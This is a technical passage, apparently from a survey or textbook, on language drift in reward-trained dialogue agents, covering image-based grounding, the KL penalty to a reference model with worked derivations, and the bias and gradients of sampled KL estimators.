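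The fluency score differs from a KL penalty, although both use the likelihood of a message under a frozen model. The language model behind the fluency score doesn't take the French as input. A KL penalty would compare the policy with a frozen copy of the French-English translator, which does. Given "veste noire", that copy would assign a high probability to "black". Given "enfant", it would favor "child", so the penalty for "punk" would be heavy. A KL penalty also includes the entropy of the policy, which a plain likelihood reward leaves out. (Lee and colleagues added a separate entropy bonus to encourage exploration.) Their comparison doesn't include a KL penalty of this kind, so the failures of their fluency score don't show that one would fail in the same way.

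Their models were small even for 2019, with a single recurrent layer of 256 units in each translator. The sentences were short descriptions of visible scenes, which are about the best case for a score that measures how well text matches an image. The researchers believed that their findings would apply to reward training of language models in general, but one game with captions is not enough evidence to establish that.

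### Agents that talk about pictures

In Lee and colleagues' game, the image was an addition to the main task. Other researchers built games in which the task is to find the right image, so a separate grounding score might seem unnecessary.

Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had a questioner work out which image an answerer was looking at. The questioner starts with a one-sentence caption and asks ten questions. After each answer it predicts $\hat y_t$, a vector of features that describes the hidden image. Both agents receive as reward the amount by which the exchange brought the prediction closer to the true vector $y$:

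$$r_t = \lVert y - \hat y_{t-1} \rVert^2 - \lVert y - \hat y_t \rVert^2$$

One experiment tested this reward on agents that began with meaningless symbols instead of human language. It used 64 artificial images, each a combination of shape, colour and style. In pilot runs where the answerer had at least 64 symbols, it ignored the questions and named the whole image with one symbol. When the researchers cut its vocabulary to four symbols, the agents developed a code in which the questioner used "X" to ask for the colour and the answerer used "1" to mean purple. Every symbol in this code referred to something visible, but nobody else could read it. A reward for identifying an image makes messages informative about the image, but doesn't favour the words that people use.

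For real photographs, Das and colleagues therefore began with supervised training on human dialogues about 68,000 images, then moved gradually to reinforcement. At first, they used supervised training for nine of the ten rounds in each dialogue and the reward only for the last. With each pass through the data, they switched one more round to the reward, until no supervised term remained. MIXER uses the same schedule with words instead of rounds of dialogue. *Improving Generative Visual Dialog by Answering Diverse Questions*, a 2019 follow-up, stopped switching while four rounds were still supervised. Das and colleagues also trained one answerer on both losses throughout, with a weight of 1 on human answers and 10 on the reward, and it predicted human answers better than any of their other models.

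People who read the finished dialogues had to find the image among 16 candidates. They gave it an average rank of 2.73 after reading the reinforcement-trained agents' dialogues and 3.70 after reading the supervised agents'. Das and colleagues concluded that the agents had not deviated from English. *Dialog without Dialog Data* (Cogswell, Lu and colleagues, 2020), which shares two authors with the 2017 paper, described the earlier system's language as having diverged and become difficult to understand. The human test measured how well readers could find an image, and the supervised dialogues used for comparison often got stuck in loops, so the test doesn't settle whether the agents' language had diverged.

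Cogswell and colleagues wanted an agent to learn a new guessing game without any human dialogues from that game. Their questioner first learned from single human questions about pairs of similar photographs. It then had to ask several questions in a row about up to nine images, trained only on whether its final guess was correct. Like the latent-action model of Zhao and colleagues, it chooses a discrete code, and a separate speaker turns the code into words. Cogswell's team froze the speaker before training on the game. They compared the result with the same agent before game training, and with a conventional model that has no discrete code and whose speaker keeps learning. Each cell of the table gives the accuracy of the final guess, then the perplexity of the questions under a model of human questions.

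| Game | Before game training | Conventional model | Discrete code, frozen speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 similar photos, 5 questions | 67%, 2.62 | 74%, 10.62 | 87%, 2.60 |
| 9 random photos, 9 questions | 18%, 2.72 | 78%, 40.66 | 53%, 2.55 |
| 9 bird photos, 9 questions | 36%, 2.56 | 38%, 20.92 | 74%, 2.47 |

The conventional model drifted in every game, even though its only task was to identify photographs and its partner was frozen. The partner was an ordinary question-answering model that gives some answer to almost any string of words. If gibberish produces answers that differ from image to image, the questioner can learn to use those answers to tell the images apart. In the game with nine random photos, the drifted model beat the readable one by 25 percentage points.

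The advantage disappeared when people answered the questions. The agent with the frozen speaker then found the right image 69% of the time, compared with 45% for the conventional model and 23% for the agent before game training. Freezing the speaker played only a minor role in preventing drift. How the researchers trained the code in the first stage mattered more, and probably also mattered more than the code being discrete. The researchers also found that the improvement in guessing came more from learning to keep track of the dialogue than from asking better questions.

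An older approach gives the speaker a second task with human labels. *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a review, describes a speaker that alternated between ordinary image classification and a communication game. In the game, the speaker sees one picture of a dog and the listener has to find a different dog. Messages about the background or brightness no longer help, so the category is the natural thing to describe. Changing the pictures only slightly improved how well the symbols matched human categories, to 45%.

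An image can also be used to correct wording without further training. *Curing Semantic Drift* (2025) deals with large models whose descriptions drift away from the image within a single answer. Often a word that fits the image is among the model's top candidates, but the model chooses another that only sounds plausible. The proposed method checks the candidates against the image at each step and adjusts their scores before the model picks one. This kind of drift shows the same weakness of likelihood as a guide to meaning, although its cause isn't reward training.

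### Borrowing words from a language model

Many cooperative tasks have neither captions nor human dialogues. Li, Nourkhiz Mahjoub and colleagues (2024), in *Language Grounded Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Human-interpretable Communication*, used a large language model as the source of human-like messages. Their agents exchange vectors instead of words. The researchers first had language models such as GPT-4 play the same task through a text interface, and recorded what each wrote for a given observation $o$ and action $a$. During reinforcement learning, a second loss pulls each agent's vector $c$ toward the embedding of the recorded message, which is a vector that represents its meaning:

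$$L_{\text{sup}} = \sum_{t}\sum_{i}\left[1 - \cos\left(c_t^i,\, D(o_t^i, a_t^i)\right)\right]$$

The sum runs over time steps $t$ and agents $i$, and $D$ looks up the recorded message. If the situation isn't in the records, $D$ returns a vector of zeros and the loss doesn't guide the agent. To read an agent's message, a person finds the recorded sentence whose embedding is closest to the message vector.

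Li and colleagues report that this loss preserved task performance, sped up the learning of communication and let agents work with partners they had not trained with. The sentences a person reads are always fluent because a language model wrote them, so their fluency is weak evidence about the agents. Two vectors can have the same nearest sentence and still differ in ways that a trained partner has learned to use. The method also relies on the language model to describe the situation correctly, and Li and colleagues note that such models often lack grounding in the environment.

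Later systems differ in what the messages have to match. Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train agents to produce and interpret descriptions of what they observe, and report that these agents work better with new partners than agents that invent their own codes. Du, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Efficient and Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication*, compress messages into discrete symbols and align the symbols with text from a language model. A further loss keeps the symbols consistent between agents. Lin (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, found that agents could develop a common language by broadcasting compressed versions of their own observations. This method grounds the messages in the environment but does not link them to human words.

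### Words that no picture can fix

An image score can correct a word only if using the wrong one makes the message fit the picture less well. "Punk" for "child" is easy to catch because photographs of the two differ. "Child" and "toddler" fit many of the same photographs, so swapping them would lower the score only slightly. Words like "the" and "to" refer to nothing visible. In Lee and colleagues' data, the image score improved them much less than it improved verbs and adjectives, and most of the improvement in those words had already come from the fluency score.

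Much of what people say can't be shown in a picture. In the negotiation game, a photograph of the books, hats and balls could help keep the word "hat" referring to hats, but it couldn't show whether "I agree" accepts an offer or comes before another demand. The same problem arises with negation, promises, prices, reasons and the working of a maths problem. An observation-based loss like that of Li and colleagues can cover more of these words because it takes the agent's action into account, but only where the language model used them properly in the first place.

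Cogswell and colleagues also object that scoring each message directly against a known image, as Lee and colleagues do, is impractical in a dialogue of many rounds. A question such as "is anyone wearing a hat?" can be useful even when the answer is no, so a good match with the target image is the wrong thing to reward.

Private meanings are even harder to detect. In Lazaridou and colleagues' game, an image score might penalize "Mike has a hat" because it fits both scenes, but the score couldn't show what else the trained listener took the sentence to mean.

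## The KL penalty and the policy it produces

With a KL penalty, training maximizes the average reward minus a charge for diverging from the frozen reference model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\,r(y)\,] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $y$ is an output and $r(y)$ is its reward. The penalty coefficient $\beta$ is the extra reward needed to justify one more nat of divergence. In real systems every probability also depends on a prompt, which the formulas below leave out.

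### The best policy under the penalty

The best policy for this objective has a short formula:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

To see why, write the KL divergence out in full and move the reward inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}} = \beta \ln Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

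The term $\beta \ln Z$ doesn't depend on the policy. The last term is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only maximum.

If the three ways of asking for the balls earn rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta = 1$, the formula multiplies their reference probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The products are 0.7, 0.54 and 0.74, and dividing each by their sum turns them into probabilities.

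| Message | Reference | Reward | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I'd like the balls | 0.7 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.09 |
| balls please | 0.2 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| balls balls balls | 0.1 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

The average reward is 0.4 under the reference. At $\beta = 1$ it is 1.02, with a divergence from the reference of 0.34 nats, and at $\beta = 0.5$ it is 1.62, with a divergence of 1.21 nats.

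If all three messages earn the same reward, the exponential factor cancels and the best policy is the reference itself. So if chance makes an odd phrase more common during training, later updates reverse the change. More generally, outputs that earn equal rewards keep the proportions they had in the reference.

An output with zero probability under the reference stays at zero however high its reward. A softmax never gives exactly zero, so in real models a high enough reward can make up for a very low reference probability. With $\beta = 0.02$, the value OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a sentence $10^{30}$ times less likely than another under the reference becomes equally likely under the optimal policy if its reward is about 1.4 higher. But training can only reinforce sentences that it samples, and a policy that starts from the reference will practically never sample one that unlikely unless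 earlier updates have gradually made it more likely.

### Likelihood and entropy

The penalty is the sum of two familiar terms:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + H(\pi), \qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y) \ln \pi(y)$$

The first is the average log-likelihood of the policy's outputs under the reference. The second is the policy's entropy, which is highest when the policy spreads its probability evenly.

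Without the entropy term, the objective is the average of $r(y) + \beta \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over the policy's outputs. The policy maximizes this average by always writing the output with the largest sum. If every message gets the same reward, that output is the reference's most common message, so the policy writes "I'd like the balls" every time. With the full KL penalty, the policy would keep the reference's probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

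Using likelihood alone also makes the best policy change abruptly with $\beta$. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the best policy always produces "balls balls balls" at $\beta = 1$ and always produces "I'd like the balls" at $\beta = 1.1$. With the KL penalty, the same change in $\beta$ only lowers the probability of "balls balls balls" from 0.37 to 0.34.

An entropy bonus without the likelihood term fails in another way. The best policy is then proportional to $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, which doesn't involve the reference, so a random string of words is as probable as a good sentence with the same reward. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives examples from a version of GPT-2 trained to continue stories in a positive tone. With no penalty or bonus, one continuation included "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" An entropy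 bonus alone gave more varied nonsense, such as "Love this ride instantly tightly".

### Melodies, a signalling game and chatbots

Penalizing divergence from a fixed policy came from KL control, a branch of control theory. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied it to pretrained sequence models, starting with music. They trained a small recurrent network on melodies from 30,000 songs and kept a frozen copy as the reference. They then rewarded the network for following textbook rules of composition, such as staying in key and repeating motifs. They knew these rules didn't fully describe good music, so they wanted the network to retain most of what it had learned from real songs.

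"Sequence Tutor" compared three ways of fine-tuning a network that generates melodies. One used only the log-likelihood under a frozen copy of the original network, and the other two, Ψ-learning and G-learning, used the full KL objective. The original network often got stuck on one note, and 63% of its notes belonged to an excessively repeated run. All three methods cut this to almost zero and raised the share of notes in a motif from 6% to between 69% and 76%. A network trained only on the rules of music theory chose notes that were essentially random by the standards of the frozen copy, with an average probability of about 1 in 38 when there were 38 possible actions.

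Listeners preferred the melodies of all three versions to those of the original network. They didn't significantly prefer Ψ-learning to the likelihood-only version, and they liked G-learning least of the three. So this experiment supports keeping a reference but doesn't show a benefit from the entropy term. One reason may be that the researchers drew the likelihood-only version's notes at random, favouring those with higher estimated value. This restored some of the variety that its objective doesn't encourage, since the best policy under that objective is deterministic.

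In a second experiment, on strings that encode drug-like molecules, the reward and the reference both pushed the model in the wrong direction. The share of valid molecules rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, but the molecules became simpler and contained more carbon, and a standard score of drug-likeness fell from 0.678 to 0.417. Carbon was already very common in the training data, and simple molecules also scored well on several parts of the reward. Before this run, the researchers had to add penalties to stop the model from writing "N" repeatedly or long chains of "C".

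*Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (Havrylov and Titov, 2017) applied a KL penalty to invented messages. A sender sees a photograph and writes up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000, and a receiver has to find the photograph among 128. The sender is trained from scratch, so it has no earlier version to use as the reference. The reference is a separate language model trained on human captions, and the penalty is $\mathrm{KL}(q(m \mid t) \,\|\, p(m))$, where $t$ is the target image.

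| Training | Correct image | Updates needed | Omission score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 95.65% | 27,600 | 0.193 |
| KL penalty | 52.51% | 11,600 | 0.258 |
| Receiver trained on human captions | 52.51% | 16,100 | 0.287 |

The two identical success rates may be a coincidence or a copying error. The omission score measures how far the receiver's probability for the right image falls when the most important word is removed. English sentences score high because a few content words carry most of the information. The penalty brought the messages closer to English in this respect and sped up training, but the pair found the right image only about half the time.

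Part of that loss may come from the choice of reference, because the caption model doesn't see the image. Averaged over images, the penalty splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_t\,\mathrm{KL}(q(m \mid t) \,\|\, p(m)) = I(m; t) + \mathrm{KL}(q(m) \,\|\, p(m))$$

The first part of the penalty is the mutual information between message and image, which measures how much a message reveals about the image. The second part measures how far the overall mix of messages is from English. A sender that wrote perfect English would still be penalized for every nat of information it conveyed, and picking one image out of 128 with certainty takes 4.9 nats. A reference model that receives the same input as the policy removes this penalty for anything the reference would also produce.

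Havrylov and Titov called their penalty a weak form of grounding, because "red" might refer to something quite different in the agents' language than in English. So they also trained the sender directly on human captions for a quarter of the images while it played the game on the rest. This sender's captions scored about the same as those of a sender trained on the captions alone.

The first large test with human conversation partners was *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019). The researchers put more than 40 chatbots online, collected 14,232 pairs of human messages and bot replies, and then trained new bots on this fixed collection. The reward combined a bonus for asking questions with signs that a person was enjoying the chat, such as positive sentiment, longer conversations and the number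 of times they typed "ha".

Training on a fixed dataset gives a further reason to stay near a reference. The model must estimate the value of replies that are not in the dataset, and these estimates are noisy. If it always picks the reply with the highest estimate, it tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated. The penalty favours replies like those in the dataset.

Crowd workers then chatted with the new bots and rated them on seven-point scales. Average fluency was 2.36 for standard Q-learning and 3.24 with a KL penalty added. The total score across five qualities, out of 35, was 11.9 without the penalty and 14.0 with it. The bot without a penalty had learned to ask a question on every turn and to use all 30 available words, which produced lines like "where did you say to me?" The bots with the penalty became more polite and cheerful instead.

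Jaques and colleagues add in a footnote that these bots drew more positive reactions than the pretrained model but did not get higher quality ratings. In this experiment, the penalty prevented most of the damage from reward training.

### Ziegler's penalty and its controller

Ziegler and colleagues brought the penalty to a much larger pretrained model and to a reward learned from human judgments. They used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. People chose the best of four continuations, the researchers fitted a reward model to the choices, and the policy trained on the modified reward

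$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

On average over the policy's own samples, the subtracted term equals the KL penalty. (How best to estimate the penalty from samples is a separate problem.) The equation treats a text as a whole, but the probability of a text is a product of word probabilities, so the log-ratio is a sum:

$$\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \ln \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

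A program can therefore subtract part of the penalty at each token and add the reward model's score at the end. If the policy has raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.6, choosing that token reduces the reward by $1.79\beta$. Choosing a token that the policy has made less likely increases the reward slightly.

The researchers gave three reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs varied, and it keeps them in the range where the reward model is reliable. It was also part of the task, because the raters judged only style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

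A fixed $\beta$ caused a practical problem. Two runs with the same coefficient but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments the researchers therefore chose the distance and let a controller adjust $\beta$ after each step:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t)$$

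Suppose the target is 6 nats and the measured divergence is 6.6. The error is 0.1, so $\beta$ rises by 1%. If the divergence is 9 nats, the error is 0.5, but the clip reduces it to 0.2 and $\beta$ rises by 2%, the largest change allowed. At that rate, $\beta$ takes 35 steps to double. When the divergence is below the target, the same rule lowers $\beta$.

The KL targets were 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment, in continuations of 24 tokens. At 10 nats, the policy typically gives its own continuations about 22,000 times the probability that the reference does. Raters preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's in 86% of cases for description and 88% for sentiment.

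For summaries, the researchers used a fixed $\beta$ of 0.1 on news articles and 0.03 on Reddit posts. The effect of these values depends on the scale of the reward, which they had set to a standard deviation of 1 on the reference model's outputs. If one output's reward is one standard deviation higher than another's, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability ratio between them by 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$ and by about $3 \times 10^{14}$ at $\beta = 0.03$. So even a fairly small difference in reward can outweigh a strong preference in the reference model.

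They also checked the formula for $\pi^*$ against actual training. On a task where an automatic sentiment classifier supplied the reward, they drew many continuations from the reference and weighted each by $e^{r/\beta}$ to estimate the reward $\pi^*$ would get. After two million training samples, the usual number in their experiments, the trained policy's reward was still well below this estimate, so a real run may stop far short of $\pi^*$. Longer training closed most of the gap. They could check this only at small divergences, because at larger ones the best continuations are too rare to appear in samples from the reference.

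A bug in one training run showed that the KL penalty can keep a model's text fluent even when the reward favours the wrong content. The bug flipped the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced gibberish, but it also flipped the sign of the penalty, so the model stayed close to natural language. Raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, in fluent English.

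The penalty then became standard in RLHF, and InstructGPT used it. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls it the most popular form of regularization and says that most RLHF implementations use it as of 2026. The reference is usually the model after supervised instruction training. Adaptive control also stayed in use. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) started with coefficients between 0.2 and 0.4 and discarded any run that finished more than 20 nats from the reference, because such runs tended to exploit the reward with repetitive text.

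### The reference as a prior

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula for $\pi^*$ as a Bayesian update. Such an update starts with a prior distribution over possibilities, multiplies each probability by how well that possibility explains some evidence, and rescales the results to sum to one. In the formula, the reference is the prior, and $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ represents how well $y$ explains the evidence.

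For the three messages, the rewards 0, 1 and 2 can become −2, −1 and 0, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy. At $\beta = 1$, their exponentials are 0.14, 0.37 and 1, which can serve as the probabilities that a listener accepts each message. If the reference writes a message and the listener accepts it, Bayes' rule gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37 that it was the first, second or third message, the same as in the table. Halving $\beta$ squares each exponential, as if two independent listeners had both accepted the message.

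Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why the penalty is needed. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or on several if they tie. They call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even if the reward measured human preferences perfectly. Better exploration wouldn't prevent it either, because the objective itself causes it.

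Ziegler and colleagues had stated the best policy before the 2022 paper did. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which repeats the proof, describes it as a known result in research on control as inference and the same argument that justifies variational inference, a standard way of approximating Bayes' rule. The 2022 paper added an argument about which part of the method makes it work. It points out that reward maximization degenerates without a divergence term, while some methods that minimize a divergence do well without being reinforcement learning. It concludes that reinforcement learning may be the wrong framework for training language models.

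That conclusion is partly a matter of description, since both views lead to the same objective and updates. The Bayesian view is more useful for diagnosing failures because it separates two ways training can go wrong. Either $\pi^*$ is a bad target, for instance because the reward is wrong, or the policy never gets close to $\pi^*$. The view helps little in choosing $\beta$, as the paper acknowledges.

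The paper also lists as unexplained the observation that reward in RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The formula gives this relation in one simple case. If rewards under the reference follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best policy raises the average reward by $\sigma^2/\beta$ at a divergence of $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$. The gain is therefore $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, and doubling it takes four times the divergence. But this relation holds across the best policies for different values of $\beta$, whereas the observation is about a single policy during training.

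### How much variety survives

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that the penalty prevents collapse, because the best policy gives a nonzero probability to every output that has one under the reference. The policy does have this property, but the probability can be too small to matter. In the example with three messages, lowering $\beta$ to 0.1 leaves "I'd like the balls" with a probability of about 1 in 70 million.

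A network may also be unable to represent $\pi^*$ exactly, in which case the goal of training is the best policy it can represent. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses this case for rewards that are 1 for a valid answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the network can represent one policy that repeats a single, always valid answer, at a divergence of 20 nats, and another that gives varied answers, 95% of them valid, at 2 nats. At $\beta = 0.02$, the repetitive policy scores 0.60 and the varied one 0.91. At $\beta = 0.001$, the repetitive policy scores higher, at 0.98 against 0.948. For a small $\beta$, $\pi^*$ itself is both varied and valid, but if the network can't represent it, a small advantage in validity outweighs a large loss of variety. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction.

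*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), like Korbak's paper, attributes mode collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward. It argues that the KL term only opposes the pressure toward collapse and needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability under the policy, which makes the best policy produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. A KL penalty would then serve only to keep the policy near the reference.

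A large $\beta$ can make the policy less accurate. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the variety of outputs keeps falling without a KL penalty, and that a penalty preserves some of it but lowers accuracy on the training problems. This tradeoff is worthwhile when the pretrained model used as the reference is already fairly good, because the variety then helps on new problems. If that model is weak, the penalty holds the policy close to a model that can't do the task.

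### PPO limits each step

Many RLHF systems, including Ziegler's, train with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which also limits how much the policy changes. PPO compares the policy with the version from just before the current round of updates and discourages large changes in the probabilities of the sampled outputs. Some versions of PPO, and an earlier method called trust region policy optimization, use a KL divergence for this. Lambert distinguishes this trust-region calculation from the KL penalty, which is easy to confuse with it but compares the policy with a fixed reference model.

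A limit on each update slows drift but doesn't bound the total. Suppose that no update can raise the odds of "balls balls balls" by more than a fifth, and that the phrase starts with a probability of 0.1. If the reward slightly favours the phrase every time, its probability can reach 0.91 after 25 updates. The comparison model is replaced with the new policy after each update, so nothing pulls the probability back toward 0.1.

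The step limit also leaves the best policy unchanged. Jaques and colleagues noted this about the original version of Ψ-learning, which used the previous iteration's policy as its prior and so still solved the ordinary reward problem, but with more cautious updates. They replaced that moving prior with the frozen pretrained network, which changes the best policy. However, a fixed reference doesn't make individual updates safe. One oversized step can still ruin a policy before the penalty affects the next step, which is why Ziegler's team used PPO to train on a reward that included the KL penalty.

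## Estimating the penalty from samples

The formula for the KL penalty contains a sum over every possible output, which no program can compute for whole sentences. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens, and a language model gives each of them some probability. Training programs therefore use texts sampled from the policy to estimate the divergence. They also need the gradient of the penalty, and differentiating an estimator that is correct on average for the divergence can still produce the wrong gradient.

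### Three estimators

The simplest estimate is the log-ratio from the previous section, averaged over texts the policy has written. Lambert's textbook uses this estimate in its sample code.

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post, compared this estimate with two others. For a token sampled from the policy, let $\rho = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ be the reference's probability for it divided by the policy's. The three estimators are

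$$k_1 = -\ln \rho, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln \rho)^2, \qquad k_3 = \rho - 1 - \ln \rho$$

An estimator is unbiased if its average over many samples equals the true value. $k_1$ is unbiased, but it is negative for any token that the reference finds more likely than the policy does, so single estimates scatter widely. $k_2$ is never negative and usually scatters less, but it is biased. $k_3$ adds $\rho - 1$ to $k_1$. This term averages to zero, because $\sum \pi \cdot (\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi) = \sum \pi_{\text{ref}} = 1$, so $k_3$ is also unbiased. The term is positive exactly when $k_1$ is negative, so it can cancel much of the scatter.

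The earlier example, in which reward training moved the policy's probabilities to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, shows the difference. The table treats each message as a single token.

| Sampled message | ρ | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I'd like the balls | 3.5 | −1.25 | 0.78 | 1.25 |
| balls please | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| balls balls balls | 0.17 | 1.79 | 1.61 | 0.96 |
| Average under the policy | | 0.82 | 1.12 | 0.82 |
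| Standard deviation | | 1.25 | 0.64 | 0.43 |

$k_1$ and $k_3$ both average to the true 0.82 nats, and $k_3$ scatters about a third as much. $k_2$ comes out 36% too high.

Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. At a true divergence of 0.005 nats, the standard deviation was 20 times the true value for $k_1$ and 1.42 times for $k_2$ and $k_3$, and the bias of $k_2$ was only 0.2%. At 0.5 nats, the standard deviations of $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ were 2, 1.73 and 1.7 times the true value, and the bias of $k_2$ was 25%. He concluded that $k_3$ appeared to be strictly better than $k_2$.

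Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, object that $k_3$ is not guaranteed to have a lower variance than $k_1$. Suppose the policy has cut the probability of "I'd like the balls" to 0.001 and moved the rest to "balls balls balls". The first sentence now has a $\rho$ of 700 and a $k_3$ of about 692. It appears on average once in a thousand samples, so most estimates are too low and a few are far too high. The standard deviation of $k_3$ is about 22, against 0.9 for $k_1$.

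Their alternative samples texts from the policy, computes the exact KL for the next token at each position, and adds up the results. The exact computation is feasible because the sum at each position has only one term for each token in the vocabulary. They prove that this estimate is unbiased and never has a higher variance than $k_1$. In tests with a GPT-2 model trained to write positive film reviews, a version that estimates the gradient also made training more stable, and the resulting models more often achieved the highest reward for a given divergence.

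### Two halves of one gradient

A change in the policy affects the average of an estimator $k$ in two ways. It changes the value of $k$ for each text, and it changes how often the policy writes that text. The full gradient has a term for each:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[k] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\nabla k] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[k\,\nabla \ln \pi(y)]$$

Most training programs compute only one of these terms. Putting $k$ in the loss and differentiating it automatically gives $\mathbb{E}[\nabla k]$, because the software treats the sampled texts as constants. Subtracting $k$ from the reward gives $\mathbb{E}[k\,\nabla \ln \pi]$, because REINFORCE treats the reward as a constant.

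For $k_1$, the loss term is zero on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\nabla k_1] = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla \ln \pi(y) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

Putting $k_1$ in the reward gives the whole gradient of the reverse KL, while putting it in the loss adds only noise. Ziegler and colleagues correctly subtracted the log-ratio from the reward.

Differentiating $k_2$ gives $-\ln \rho\,\nabla \ln \pi$, which is the same gradient you get from putting $k_1$ in the reward. So $k_2$ in the loss has the right gradient even though its value is biased.

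With $k_3$ in the loss, the gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\nabla k_3] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[(1 - \rho)\,\nabla \ln \pi(y)] = -\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla \ln \pi(y) = \nabla\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

This is the gradient of the forward KL. Since $k_3$ is an unbiased estimate of the reverse KL, the two terms in the gradient of its expectation must add up to the reverse KL's gradient. Putting $k_3$ in the reward therefore gives the gradient of the reverse KL minus that of the forward KL.

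The next table shows how each choice would change the raw scores of the three messages in the example. The numbers are averages over all samples, before multiplying by $\beta$.

| Placement | I'd like the balls | balls please | balls balls balls | Quantity minimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in reward, or k2 in loss | +0.42 | +0.16 | −0.58 | Reverse KL |
| k1 in loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| k3 in loss | +0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | Forward KL |
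| k3 in reward | −0.08 | +0.16 | −0.08 | Reverse KL minus forward KL |

$k_3$ is positive whether the policy overuses a sentence or underuses it, so using it as a penalty in the reward discourages both. In this example, the penalty is 1.25 for the good sentence, "I'd like the balls", and 0.96 for the repetitive one. This makes the good sentence even rarer, although the policy already uses it too little.

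Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out the gradients for all three estimators in the loss. They found the mistake of differentiating a KL estimate in open-source projects and in published pseudocode for Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). This algorithm, widely used to train reasoning models, samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It puts $k_3$ in the loss. Tang and Munos call this a bug, since the pull toward the reference comes entirely from the $\rho - 1$ that Schulman added to reduce variance. (They call the forward KL "reverse", because it reverses the intended order.)

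If the task gave no reward, $k_3$ in the loss would still lead the policy back to the reference. With a reward, it leads to a different best policy:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for the three messages and $\beta = 1$, the probabilities are 0.32, 0.17 and 0.51. The intended penalty gives 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37, so "balls balls balls" is considerably less likely under the intended penalty with the same coefficient.

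### From tokens to sentences

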